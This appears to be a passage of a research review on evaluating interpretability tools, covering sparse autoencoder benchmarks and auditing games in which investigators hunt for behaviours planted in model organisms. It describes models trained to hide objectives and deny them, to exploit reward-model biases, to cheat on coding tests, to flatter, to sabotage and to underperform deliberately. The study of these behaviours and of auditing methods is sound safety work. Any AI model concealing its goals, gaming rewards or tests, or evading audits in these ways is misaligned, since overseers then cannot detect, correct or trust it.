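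SCR and TPP with 500 features removed fell as training went on. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that a barely trained SAE is better than a finished one. With only ten features removed, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. TPP rose for all four SAEs in the varied group when ten or fewer features were removed, but fell for all four when 50 or more were removed. A researcher's choice of setting would therefore determine whether training appeared to help or harm.

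A score that falls with longer training may still be correct, because longer training could conceivably split concepts into finer pieces. Karvonen and colleagues explained the drop in SCR for larger SAEs in the same way. Nobody can rule out such splitting on a real language model, because the true features are unknown.

The other scores mostly rose with training, but some separated the SAEs more clearly than others. For the varied group, Chanin divided the spread between SAEs by the typical fluctuation between checkpoints. When this ratio is close to 1, which SAE ranks first at any one checkpoint is largely a matter of chance. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, about 4 for k-sparse probing at k = 1, and 1.8 for automated interpretation.

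The similar group was a harder test, and a more realistic one. Because he had three random starts for every version, Chanin could split the variance of each score into three parts and calculate how much came from the design itself:

share = V_version / (V_version + V_start + V_checkpoint)

V_version is the variance between the average scores of the four versions, V_start is the variance between random starts of the same version, and V_checkpoint is the variance within a single training run. Noise alone also produces a share above zero, so he simulated 5,000 experiments in which the versions did not differ. The share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand of them, so he used 0.20 as the threshold for a reliable signal.

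Only seven of the 34 metrics, which include the same test at several settings, cleared the threshold. Four of the seven belong to SAEBench's core group of reconstruction and related measures. The others were sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, with shares of 0.27 and 0.25, and RAVEL's overall score, with 0.25. SCR with ten features removed had a share of 0.09, and k-sparse probing at k = 1 had 0.05. In that k-sparse probing test, 71% of the variance came from the random start, so a team that trains each version once would mostly be picking the version with the luckier start.

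The four versions may be about equally good, in which case the low shares would be correct. Reconstruction error ranked them in the same order from every start, though, so they differed in some consistent way. It ranked the version with one nested size first, while sae-probes at k = 5 consistently ranked the version with two first. Even the steadiest scores therefore gave different winners, and on a real model there was no way to check which was right.

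### How far the scores agree

Chanin measured this kind of disagreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same n SAEs:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an SAE's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give ρ = 1, unrelated rankings average 0, and reversed rankings give −1. With four SAEs, swapping two adjacent ones lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8.

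After he dropped the metrics that fluctuated more than they varied between SAEs, the average correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 for the varied group and 0.08 for the similar group. A win on one metric is therefore moderate evidence that an SAE will win on others when the SAEs differ greatly, but almost no evidence when they are similar.

Low agreement is partly to be expected from a suite built to measure separate qualities. An SAE might keep gender apart from profession and still have features that are hard to describe. But this explains less well why k-sparse probing at k = 1 and at k = 10, two settings of a single test, had a correlation of −0.4 in the similar group. The individual correlations are crude because each comes from ranking four SAEs, and those for the similar group use only one of the three random starts. The averages deserve more weight because they cover many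 pairs.

### Scoring SAEs on features that researchers built

A score can be steady and still measure the wrong thing. To test for that, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, the artificial data that he and Garriga-Alonso had designed. It builds each activation x, a list of 768 numbers, from 16,384 features:

x = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength cᵢ, which is usually zero, and b is a constant offset. About 34 features are active at a time. There are more than 21 features for every dimension, so their directions overlap and interfere, as researchers believe features do in language models. Some features are far more common than others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees to imitate nested concepts such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". A feature in a tree can be active only when its parent is, and features with the same parent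 are never active together.

Since they know every direction and every strength, they can measure how well an SAE recovers the features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs the SAE's decoder directions with true directions, one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible:

MCC = average of |wⱼ · dᵢ| over the matched pairs

Here wⱼ is the decoder direction of SAE feature j, and a score of 1 means that every pair matches perfectly. A second measure, F1, checks whether each SAE feature is active at the right times:

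F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the fraction of the feature's activations that are correct, and R is the fraction of true cases on which it activates. A feature that activated on 98% of true cases but was wrong in 20% of its activations would have an F1 of about 0.88, which is roughly the average for the best SAEs. Logistic regression, trained with labels on the same artificial activations, reached 0.974. SAEs therefore score lower than ordinary probes even on data where every concept is a single direction, so their poor results on real models can't be explained entirely by a flawed theory of how models store concepts.

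SynthSAEBench also shows that reconstruction can mislead, even though it is a steady metric. A Matching Pursuit SAE selects features one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained. It had the best reconstruction of the five architectures but poor MCC and F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its recovery of the true features got worse. Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery despite poor reconstruction. The audit nonetheless recommends reporting reconstruction by default and describes its validity as high, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

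For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data, using five architectures at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 features, and he assumed that it would learn roughly the 4,096 most common true ones. He added four controls:

- an SAE with random weights
- another with random weights, adjusted to keep about 25 features active
- a trained SAE with its decoder directions shuffled among its features
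- a perfect SAE, built from the true features

He then wrote artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. The probing version has 92 tasks, some of which test whether a particular feature is active. Others test a combination of features, because a human concept such as "the letter L" might correspond to one feature for the capital and another for the lowercase letter. Some tasks concern only rare features that the SAEs had no room to learn, so a good score shouldn't track SAE quality on them.

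The table gives each test's rank correlation with MCC across the 35 trained SAEs. The low, middle and high settings are k = 1, 4 and 16 for probing, and 10, 100 and 500 removed features for TPP and SCR.

| Test | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single common features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing, combinations of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Probing, single rare features | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
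| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing followed true quality fairly well and was mostly unaffected by the rare features, as it should be. But at k = 16, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test could barely rank them. Probing's correlations with F1 were weaker, at 0.31, 0.46 and −0.22 for single common features. Chanin generously counts a test as valid if it follows either measure.

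TPP was unrelated to MCC at its usual setting of ten features. At every setting, it tracked quality on rare features more closely than quality on common ones, and its correlations with F1 on common features were all negative. With 500 features removed, SCR fell during training. Better SAEs also tended to score lower at this setting on the artificial data, which makes it much harder to defend the fall as a sign of real deterioration.

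Chanin advises researchers to stop using TPP and SCR. The case against TPP is strong, because it was also the noisiest test. The case against SCR depends on the setting. With ten features removed, SCR followed MCC about as well as probing did, although it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR was also sensitive to the batch size used to train its internal probe, which has nothing to do with the SAE. When Chanin raised the batch size from 16 to 64, the correlation, which here includes the control SAEs, dropped from 0.79 to 0.54.

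Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across altered versions of the artificial data. This evidence is weaker because each version had only five trained SAEs. Probing's correlation ranged from 0.00 to 1.00 on the same small sets, and he attributes the 0.00 to an irregular relation between MCC and sparsity, not to a fault in the test.

### What the artificial data could not test

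Automated interpretation requires readable text, and RAVEL requires a language model whose answers can change. The artificial data includes neither, so the audit measured how noisy these two scores are but not whether they track true quality.

Chanin partly filled this gap by shuffling the decoder of a real SAE from Gemma-2-2B, so that each feature kept its activations but pointed in another feature's direction. RAVEL's overall score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP dropped to about zero. Sae-probes stayed at 0.881 and automated interpretation at 0.790, because both use only the encoder. The most reliable score in the audit therefore can't detect a completely scrambled decoder, which is the part that matters for steering a model with an SAE's features.

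In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) damaged SAEs before training instead of afterwards. They set either the encoder or the decoder to random values, froze it, and trained the rest. In a looser version, they let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. These baselines scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on automated interpretation (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

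These results suggest that a good score is poor evidence that training found the model's own features. However, the looser baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a target unrelated to that starting point, while two random directions in Gemma's activation space would almost never reach 0.1. Chanin's control with entirely random weights scored much lower than the real SAE on sae-probes (0.745 against 0.881). The tests can apparently detect an SAE that has learned nothing, but they are less reliable at detecting one that has learned only part of what it should.

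Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data but got different results. Their data had 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, without any trees, and the SAEs had enough capacity to learn every feature. When some features were much more common than others, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered only 7–9%. Matryoshka's clear lead on SynthSAEBench may therefore depend on the trees, since the architecture was designed for concepts that contain other concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the lead held when they varied several properties of their own data, but they acknowledge that nobody knows which settings match a real language model.

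This affects how much to trust SAEBench's best-known result, because two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs came first were SCR and TPP. The remaining evidence is k-sparse probing, absorption and RAVEL, plus the support from SynthSAEBench. That is still reasonable evidence for Matryoshka over older designs, but the audit gives little reason to trust any ranking of one Matryoshka variant over another.

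### Designing a better probing benchmark

Chanin credits the success of sae-probes to two design choices. The benchmark averages over 113 datasets, so an odd result on one has little effect. It also uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to penalise large probe weights, which makes the score less dependent on arbitrary training settings.

The audit doesn't separate the effects of these two choices. Its results on artificial data come from a simpler probing test with 92 tasks, not from sae-probes itself. Other SAEBench scores could still plausibly improve in the same way, since SCR and TPP use only two datasets each and depend on how their internal probes are trained. Chanin also suggests replacing the random choice of features in automated interpretation with a reproducible one. In his check, describing the same 1,000 features every time halved the noise on the 65,000-feature SAE but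 made no difference on a smaller one.

The simplest remedy is to train every SAE several times, but this takes a lot of computing time. Each SAE in the varied group took about 12 hours to train on a high-end graphics card, and Chanin trained only one copy of each. An SAE for SynthSAEBench takes 15 to 20 minutes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose testing and diagnosing new designs on artificial data, then confirming the promising ones on real models.

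All of this measures an SAE's quality by how well it recovers features. MCC gives every matched feature equal weight, whether it would track commas or deception in a real model, and the audit doesn't measure whether an SAE helps someone predict or change what a model does. A benchmark could meet all five of Chanin's requirements and still favour an SAE that helps with neither.

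## How are methods tested on models with a planted behaviour?

To test whether a method helps people discover a behaviour, researchers need to know the behaviour in advance, so they plant one in a model, which is then called a model organism. In an auditing game, they give this model to an investigator who doesn't know what they planted. The investigator uses the method and names a behaviour, and the researchers check the answer. The difference in success rates between games played with and without the method shows how much it helped.

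### One model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game with four teams of people. Their model secretly aimed to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's replies during training in place of human raters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model acquired this aim. It was first trained on text that included made-up documents about an Oxford study, which had supposedly found 52 biases common to all reward models. The documents claimed, for instance, that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

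Four teams studied the model without knowing what the researchers had planted in it. To succeed, a team had to discover the aim behind all the model's odd habits, so noticing that it put chocolate in every recipe was not enough. Three of the four teams succeeded.

Four attempts are too few to show which tools led to success. People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time, and expert auditors are scarce and vary in skill. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced people with agents, language models that use tools to work through a task on their own and can start afresh any number of times. The paper's agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won the game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel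 and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

Interpretability tools and the search tool were key to the agents' success, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that SAEs helped only when they were trained on the same data as the model. Agents failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have been an indirect way to search for incriminating text, which is much less useful to an auditor who doesn't have that text.

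Anthropic also cautions that its agent's score may be inflated, because the researchers developed the agent on the same game they used to test it. It adds that agents fail in ways people don't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a person as much.

### Finding the objective without the training data

An auditor of a real model may have no suspicious documents to search for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the Marks game to test whether an NLA, which turns activations into text, could reveal the hidden aim directly. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that excluded the invented documents. Their auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. The agent could always talk to the model, and in different runs it also had the NLA, the SAE, a search tool for the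 training data, or some combination of these.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the auditor's reports. A report won only if it established that the audited model knew its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models; listing the habits was not enough. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until the grader's results matched theirs.

Anthropic reports that auditors without the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none that connected the habits.

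NLAs also raised the success rate when auditors could search all the training data, but not when they could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents. Auditors there often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of separate habits that auditors found, so their benefit was in helping auditors connect a habit to its cause.

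A success rate of 12–15% is low, but it is a real improvement on almost never. Some features of the set-up favoured the NLA. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had already located the reward-model concept, and the concept did not appear in the output of NLAs trained at a later layer. An auditor who didn't know the answer would not have known which layer to choose. The NLA also began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already held some information from the invented documents. Auditors could copy a real model in the same way, but doing so makes it harder to tell whether the NLA's account of the aim came from the activations or from its own weights. The researchers had also extended an older set of grading instructions to give credit for evidence from a model's internals. They had a fair reason, since they had found that the old version undervalued reports with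 such evidence, but the change was bound to favour tools that read internals.

### Fifty-six models and fourteen behaviours

A tool could do well on one model organism because of some peculiarity in how that model was trained. To address this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally, and another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

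The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways. For the demonstration models, they used 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour without describing it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For the document models, they wrote 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had behaved this way.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that demonstration models confessed to their planted behaviour on about 9% of test prompts and document models on about 51%. The test is pointless if an auditor can find the behaviour just by asking, so the researchers trained the models further not to confess. The milder version of this training had the models imitate replies that revealed nothing, and the stronger version also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two strengths of this training make 56 models.

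Planting a behaviour can also introduce unintended faults. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts and found that in about a fifth of them, the model finished its reply and then invented the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models with the stronger secrecy training, because about 11% of the examples in that training had a user's message in place of the model's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran their experiments. The results below come from the corrected models.

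### How the investigator worked

The investigator in AuditBench is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens and then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model decides whether any of the ten is right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each of the 56 target models with each set of tools, which gives 896 runs per set.

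Allowing ten guesses makes the test generous, since nine can be wrong without penalty. The test measures whether an investigator can find a problem, but not how often the investigator would raise a false alarm about a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models to check for false alarms. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two benign ones. That is encouraging, but two benign models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the saboteurs had no training in concealment. In AuditBench, an investigator could also find a genuine fault and get no credit for it, because the researchers did not remove quirks that Llama already had.

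The investigator could always chat with the target. In 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. Four were black-box tools, which change how the investigator gets text from the model:

- **Prefilling:** the investigator writes the opening words of the model's reply.
- **User sampling:** the model writes a message as if it were the user.
- **Text completion:** the model continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation.
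- **Petri:** the investigator reads reports from an existing automated auditing tool.

Three more tools were scaffolded versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. In each, an extra language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts, ran them on the target model and returned the results together.

The other five were white-box tools, which use the model's internals. They were an SAE, an activation oracle, two forms of steering and the logit lens, which converts an activation from a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. One form of steering pushed the model towards honesty, and the other towards the state it is in after a prefill that tends to draw out a confession.

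### Which tools helped

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three scaffolded tools gave the best results by a wide margin.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0 |
| Petri reports | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
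| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |

Most of the gain came from the document models. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document models with milder secrecy training and 82.6% of runs on those with stronger secrecy training. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, so its rate on demonstration models must have been about 31%.

The effect of white-box tools also depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

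| How the behaviour was planted | Secrecy training | Average effect of adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Milder | less than 1 point, at about 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | down 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | down 3.8 points |

These averages combine tools with very different results. Honesty steering lowered the overall success rate by 13 points, while the other four white-box tools averaged roughly three points above chat alone. Activation oracles and the second form of steering did best. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

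SAEs did help in one case. A model with a bias against AI regulation expresses it only when someone brings up specific legislation. On the document model with milder secrecy training, the investigator found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But the investigator found the bias in 14 of 16 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling and with text completion.

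User sampling, in which the model writes messages as a user, worked in a case where every white-box tool failed. The model in this case favours Anthropic's researchers, and the users it wrote often claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up by comparing how the model treated people from different companies, and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration model, both with the milder secrecy training.

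AuditBench's comparison between black-box and white-box tools was not entirely even. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle each gave the investigator a fixed report on 50 general prompts, and the investigator couldn't ask for a report on anything else. The scaffolded tools accepted hints and ran new prompts every time. The results therefore depend partly on how well each tool was packaged, and they don't isolate the value of the information in a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a game by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

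The researchers also had to tune the tools, for instance by choosing the steering strength and which SAE features to filter out as noise. They tuned on 12 of the 56 models, which covered six behaviours planted in both ways, all with the milder secrecy training. The overall success rates include these 12 models. White-box tools showed a clear average gain only on document models with milder secrecy training, and the researchers had used six of those 14 models for tuning, including the one biased against AI regulation. Part of the gain may therefore come from tuning, and separate results for the other 44 models would be better evidence. Tuning is less of a concern for scaffolded text completion, which did almost as well on document models with stronger secrecy training, none of which the researchers used for tuning.

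### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools with quicker tests because running the full investigator for every small design choice would have cost too much. In one test, they put a tool's output into a single prompt and asked a language model for ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, they counted how many separate outputs contained strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes for it.

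Investigators often neglected useful tools or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, they never tried it. When they had prefilling, they often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new. The scaffolded versions remove this problem because they generate varied prompts automatically.

Other tools misled investigators. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and investigators spent their time on these false leads. Petri's reports had a similar effect. Investigators who read them questioned the model only about a third as often as those who had chat alone, and half of those who read the reports used their questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. The reports helped with some behaviours. They raised successes from 17 to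 41 out of 64 on models that defer to mistaken users, but lowered them from 60 to 37 on models with a strong concern for animal welfare.

Investigators also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. Recognising that evidence supports a known answer is much easier than thinking of the answer. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the answer, but investigators then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's reports described a model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, which investigators mistook for sycophancy.

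The gap matters for evaluation because the quick tests are far closer to the final goal than a probing benchmark is. They check whether a tool's output points to the behaviour the investigator has to find, yet they did not reliably predict which tools would help. The size of the gap will depend on the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a tool's packaging may matter less as agents improve, so a stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same SAE.

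### Predicting decisions from a planted rule

An investigator with a white-box tool might also succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's internals. If the model would have explained itself when asked, the tool may only have prompted better questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate these effects. They also changed the task, so the investigator has to predict what the model will do on new inputs instead of naming a behaviour.

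Each model in Pando makes a yes-or-no decision from ten labelled fields. In one scenario, the decision is whether to buy a car, and the fields include its colour and horsepower. The researchers generate a random decision tree, a set of branching questions that leads to an answer, and train a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to follow it. In a made-up example, the first question is whether the car is red and, if it is, the next is whether it has more than 200 horsepower. Each tree uses one to four of the ten fields, and the model has to ignore the rest.

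Some models learned only to give the decision. Others also learned to explain it, either with the true rule or with a false one that mentions none of the fields that matter. There are 720 models in all, 20 for each combination of three scenarios, four tree sizes and these three kinds of training.

Every method starts from the same ten randomly chosen inputs and the tested model's decisions on them. A white-box method adds its output for those inputs. GPT-5.1 uses this information to write a hypothesis about the rule the tested model follows, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the percentage of the tested model's decisions on the new inputs that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly. Since everything else stays the same, a difference in score comes from the added information.

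Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a white-box method could add:

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

D is the set of examples, V is the model's explanation, and W is the output of the white-box method. X is a new input and Y is the model's decision on it. Acc\* is the best accuracy any predictor could achieve with the information in brackets. I measures how much W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If W adds nothing, the gain in accuracy is zero. For a gain of five percentage points, I must be at least 0.005 nats, since √(½ × 0.005) = 0.05. An evenly balanced yes-or-no decision contains about 0.69 nats. The limit applies to an ideal predictor. A tool that only restates the examples more clearly could still help a real one, such as GPT-5.1.

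The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly, averaged over tree sizes. The margin of error is about two points either way.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
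| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

A model's explanation of its own behaviour was more useful than any white-box method when it was true, but made predictions slightly worse than no extra information when it was false. Only the two gradient-based methods, plain gradients and a refinement called relevance patching, beat the examples alone whether the model gave a true explanation, a false one or none. Their lead was largest when there were few examples. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching was about ten points ahead on models that gave no explanation or a false one.

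### Why gradients did better

A gradient measures how much a slight change to part of the input would shift a model's preference for "yes" over "no". If the rule ignores colour, changing the colour should have little effect, so colour gets a low score. The logit lens shows which words an activation points towards, and the model can represent the car's colour strongly even if colour has no influence on the decision.

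Zhong and colleagues checked this explanation by giving every field an importance score under each method and analysing what made the scores vary. For relevance patching, whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variance, and the field's identity accounted for only 3%. For the logit lens, identity accounted for 47% and belonging to the rule for 2%, so this method would give much the same scores whatever rule the model followed. Scores from SAE features picked out the fields in the rule no better than chance.

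Accuracy understates how well the gradient methods found the right fields. To predict decisions, GPT-5.1 also needs the exact cut-offs, such as 200 horsepower, and ten examples are often too few to find them. The researchers also used F1 to score how well the fields in GPT-5.1's rule matched those in the true rule. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. For trees with four fields, it raised F1 by 23 points but accuracy by less than four points.

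The gradient results look less impressive next to those of an ordinary program the researchers wrote, which has no access to the model's internals. It samples many decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples, and has them vote on each new input. On models with false explanations it scored 78.5%, practically the same as relevance patching, and on models without explanations it scored 77.1%, close to plain gradients. The program is designed for rules that are decision trees, an advantage an auditor of a real model wouldn't have. Still, its result suggests that part of the gradient methods' lead comes from making up for GPT-5.1's imperfect use of the examples.

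Pando's format also suits gradients because it divides the input into ten labelled fields whose scores are easy to add up and compare, whereas a conversation in which a model flatters someone has no such fields. Failures on Pando are therefore more informative than successes, and Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle with such simple rules are unlikely to work in a real audit. They also let an automated research agent try 78 variations over about 25 hours, but it improved on relevance patching by only one or two points and found no new source of useful information.

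SAEs have done poorly in most of these games, and their training data may be part of the reason. Pando and AuditBench both used SAEs made for the original language model, before researchers planted anything in it. The SAE in the NLA test was trained on general text without the invented documents. An SAE has a fixed set of features, and it may have none for something that was rare or absent in its training data. Earlier agents did succeed with an SAE trained on the incriminating data, which fits this explanation. The poor results still count against SAEs to some extent, because someone who audits a real model often won't know what data to include.

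### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

A behaviour that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this could be true of their own models. They cite Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), who showed that training a model on narrow material changes a small and readable part of its activations. A method could detect that change and still be useless for finding a problem that developed gradually over ordinary training.

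AuditBench planted the same 14 behaviours in models in different ways. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with milder secrecy training, but in only 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with stronger secrecy training. The investigator, the tools and the behaviours were the same, so the difference came from the training. A success rate from one model with a planted behaviour is therefore very weak evidence of how often a method would work on another model.

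The ranking of tools also changed. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and the best gained only 2.1 points over it. That gain could be due to chance, because with 224 runs per tool in that group, each success rate has a standard error of nearly three points. Someone who tested only the easiest group would have concluded that scaffolded text completion solves most cases and that activation oracles clearly help.

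Document models are probably easier because their training data describes the behaviour in words. A tool that gets the model to produce text, or that translates its activations into text, can recover that description. This matters for the NLA test too, because the Marks model was also trained on documents that named the biases and described their origin. A model that learns an unwanted behaviour because training happened to reward it might contain no such description. In that respect it would resemble the demonstration models, on which white-box tools gave no average benefit.

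Natural behaviours may still be easier to find than planted ones in some respects. An ordinary model that flatters its users has usually had no training to deny it, and AuditBench's investigator reliably found flattery with chat alone. Nobody knows which of the four training recipes comes closest to a future model with a real problem, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on several kinds of model. If a tool fails even on document models with milder secrecy training, there is little reason to expect it to work on anything harder. Success on those models is weak evidence until the tool also helps with demonstration models, and so far no tool in AuditBench has clearly done so when the secrecy training was strong.

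## How are methods tested on behaviour that nobody planted?

When a behaviour develops during ordinary training, researchers don't know in advance what answer a method should give, so they have to find out. They can run the model many times and count what it does, or change its input or activations in a way that should push the result in a known direction. Sometimes they can also trace the behaviour to its cause in the training data.

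### Running the model many times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single reply is a poor guide to what a model tends to do. For example, a model partway through picking a random number from 1 to 100 might go on to say 10, 37 or 86. Running it many times from the same point would show whether it tends to pick low numbers.

*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, March 2026) introduced nine tasks, including the sycophancy and reasoning-termination tests described earlier. Eight use Qwen3-32B's chain of thought. The ninth, self-deletion, uses Gemma 3 27B. A user tells the model that it may shut itself down with a certain command if it gets frustrated, then rejects every answer it gives to a puzzle.

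| Task | What a method has to work out | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning termination | Will the model stop reasoning soon? | 50 runs from the same point |
| Self-deletion | Will Gemma use the shutdown command in its next reply? | 30 runs from the same point |
| Follow-up question | Will this reasoning make the model report more or less confidence than usual? | 100 ordinary runs and 15 that reuse the reasoning |
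| Sycophancy | Did the model agree because of the user's opinion? | 50 runs with the opinion and 50 without |
| Professor's hint | Did the model defer to a "Stanford professor"? | 50 runs with the hint and 50 without |
| Unusual answer | Does the model rarely give this answer? | At least 200 runs on the same question |
| Unusual length | Is this reasoning longer or shorter than usual? | 200 runs on the same question |
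| Answer entropy | How undecided is the model at this point? | The model's probabilities when it has to answer at once |
| Compression | Which earlier sentences does the model still need? | The change in its output without the other sentences |

The researchers compared eight methods on the first seven tasks. Three were probes: a linear probe, an SAE probe, and an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. Four were monitors, in which GPT-5.2 reads the chain of thought and gives either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 100, with or without a few labelled examples. The eighth method, TF-IDF, counts how often each word appears in a text, gives less weight to words that are common across all the texts, and passes the results to a logistic regression.

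### Will the model stop reasoning soon?

Qwen often keeps checking an answer long after finding it. On a problem about ice cream, it checked its answer 13 times without changing it. A sentence that sounds like a conclusion is therefore a poor sign that the reasoning is about to end. The researchers used this to make the task hard. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 mark every passage in which Qwen gave a final answer, then cut the reasoning off just before one of these passages.

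A case counted as "yes" if the reasoning ended 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 of the 50 runs, and as "no" if it went on for more than 200 tokens in at least 45 of them.

The 45-of-50 rule makes the labels very reliable. If Qwen had an even chance of stopping soon, 45 or more of the 50 runs would stop only about twice in a billion attempts. Even if the true chance were 80%, the case would qualify as a "yes" only about 5% of the time. But the rule also removes nearly every case that could easily go either way. A high score therefore shows that a method can recognise a decision that is almost settled, but not that it can estimate how likely Qwen is to stop.

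Longer reasoning is more likely to be near its end, so a method could do well by measuring length alone. To prevent this, the researchers balanced the "yes" and "no" cases within each 500-token length range. They also balanced them within each puzzle, so that a method couldn't benefit from recognising puzzles that often produce a "yes". This left 58 test cases, half of them "yes".

They scored each method with a measure called g-mean²:

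g-mean² = TPR × TNR

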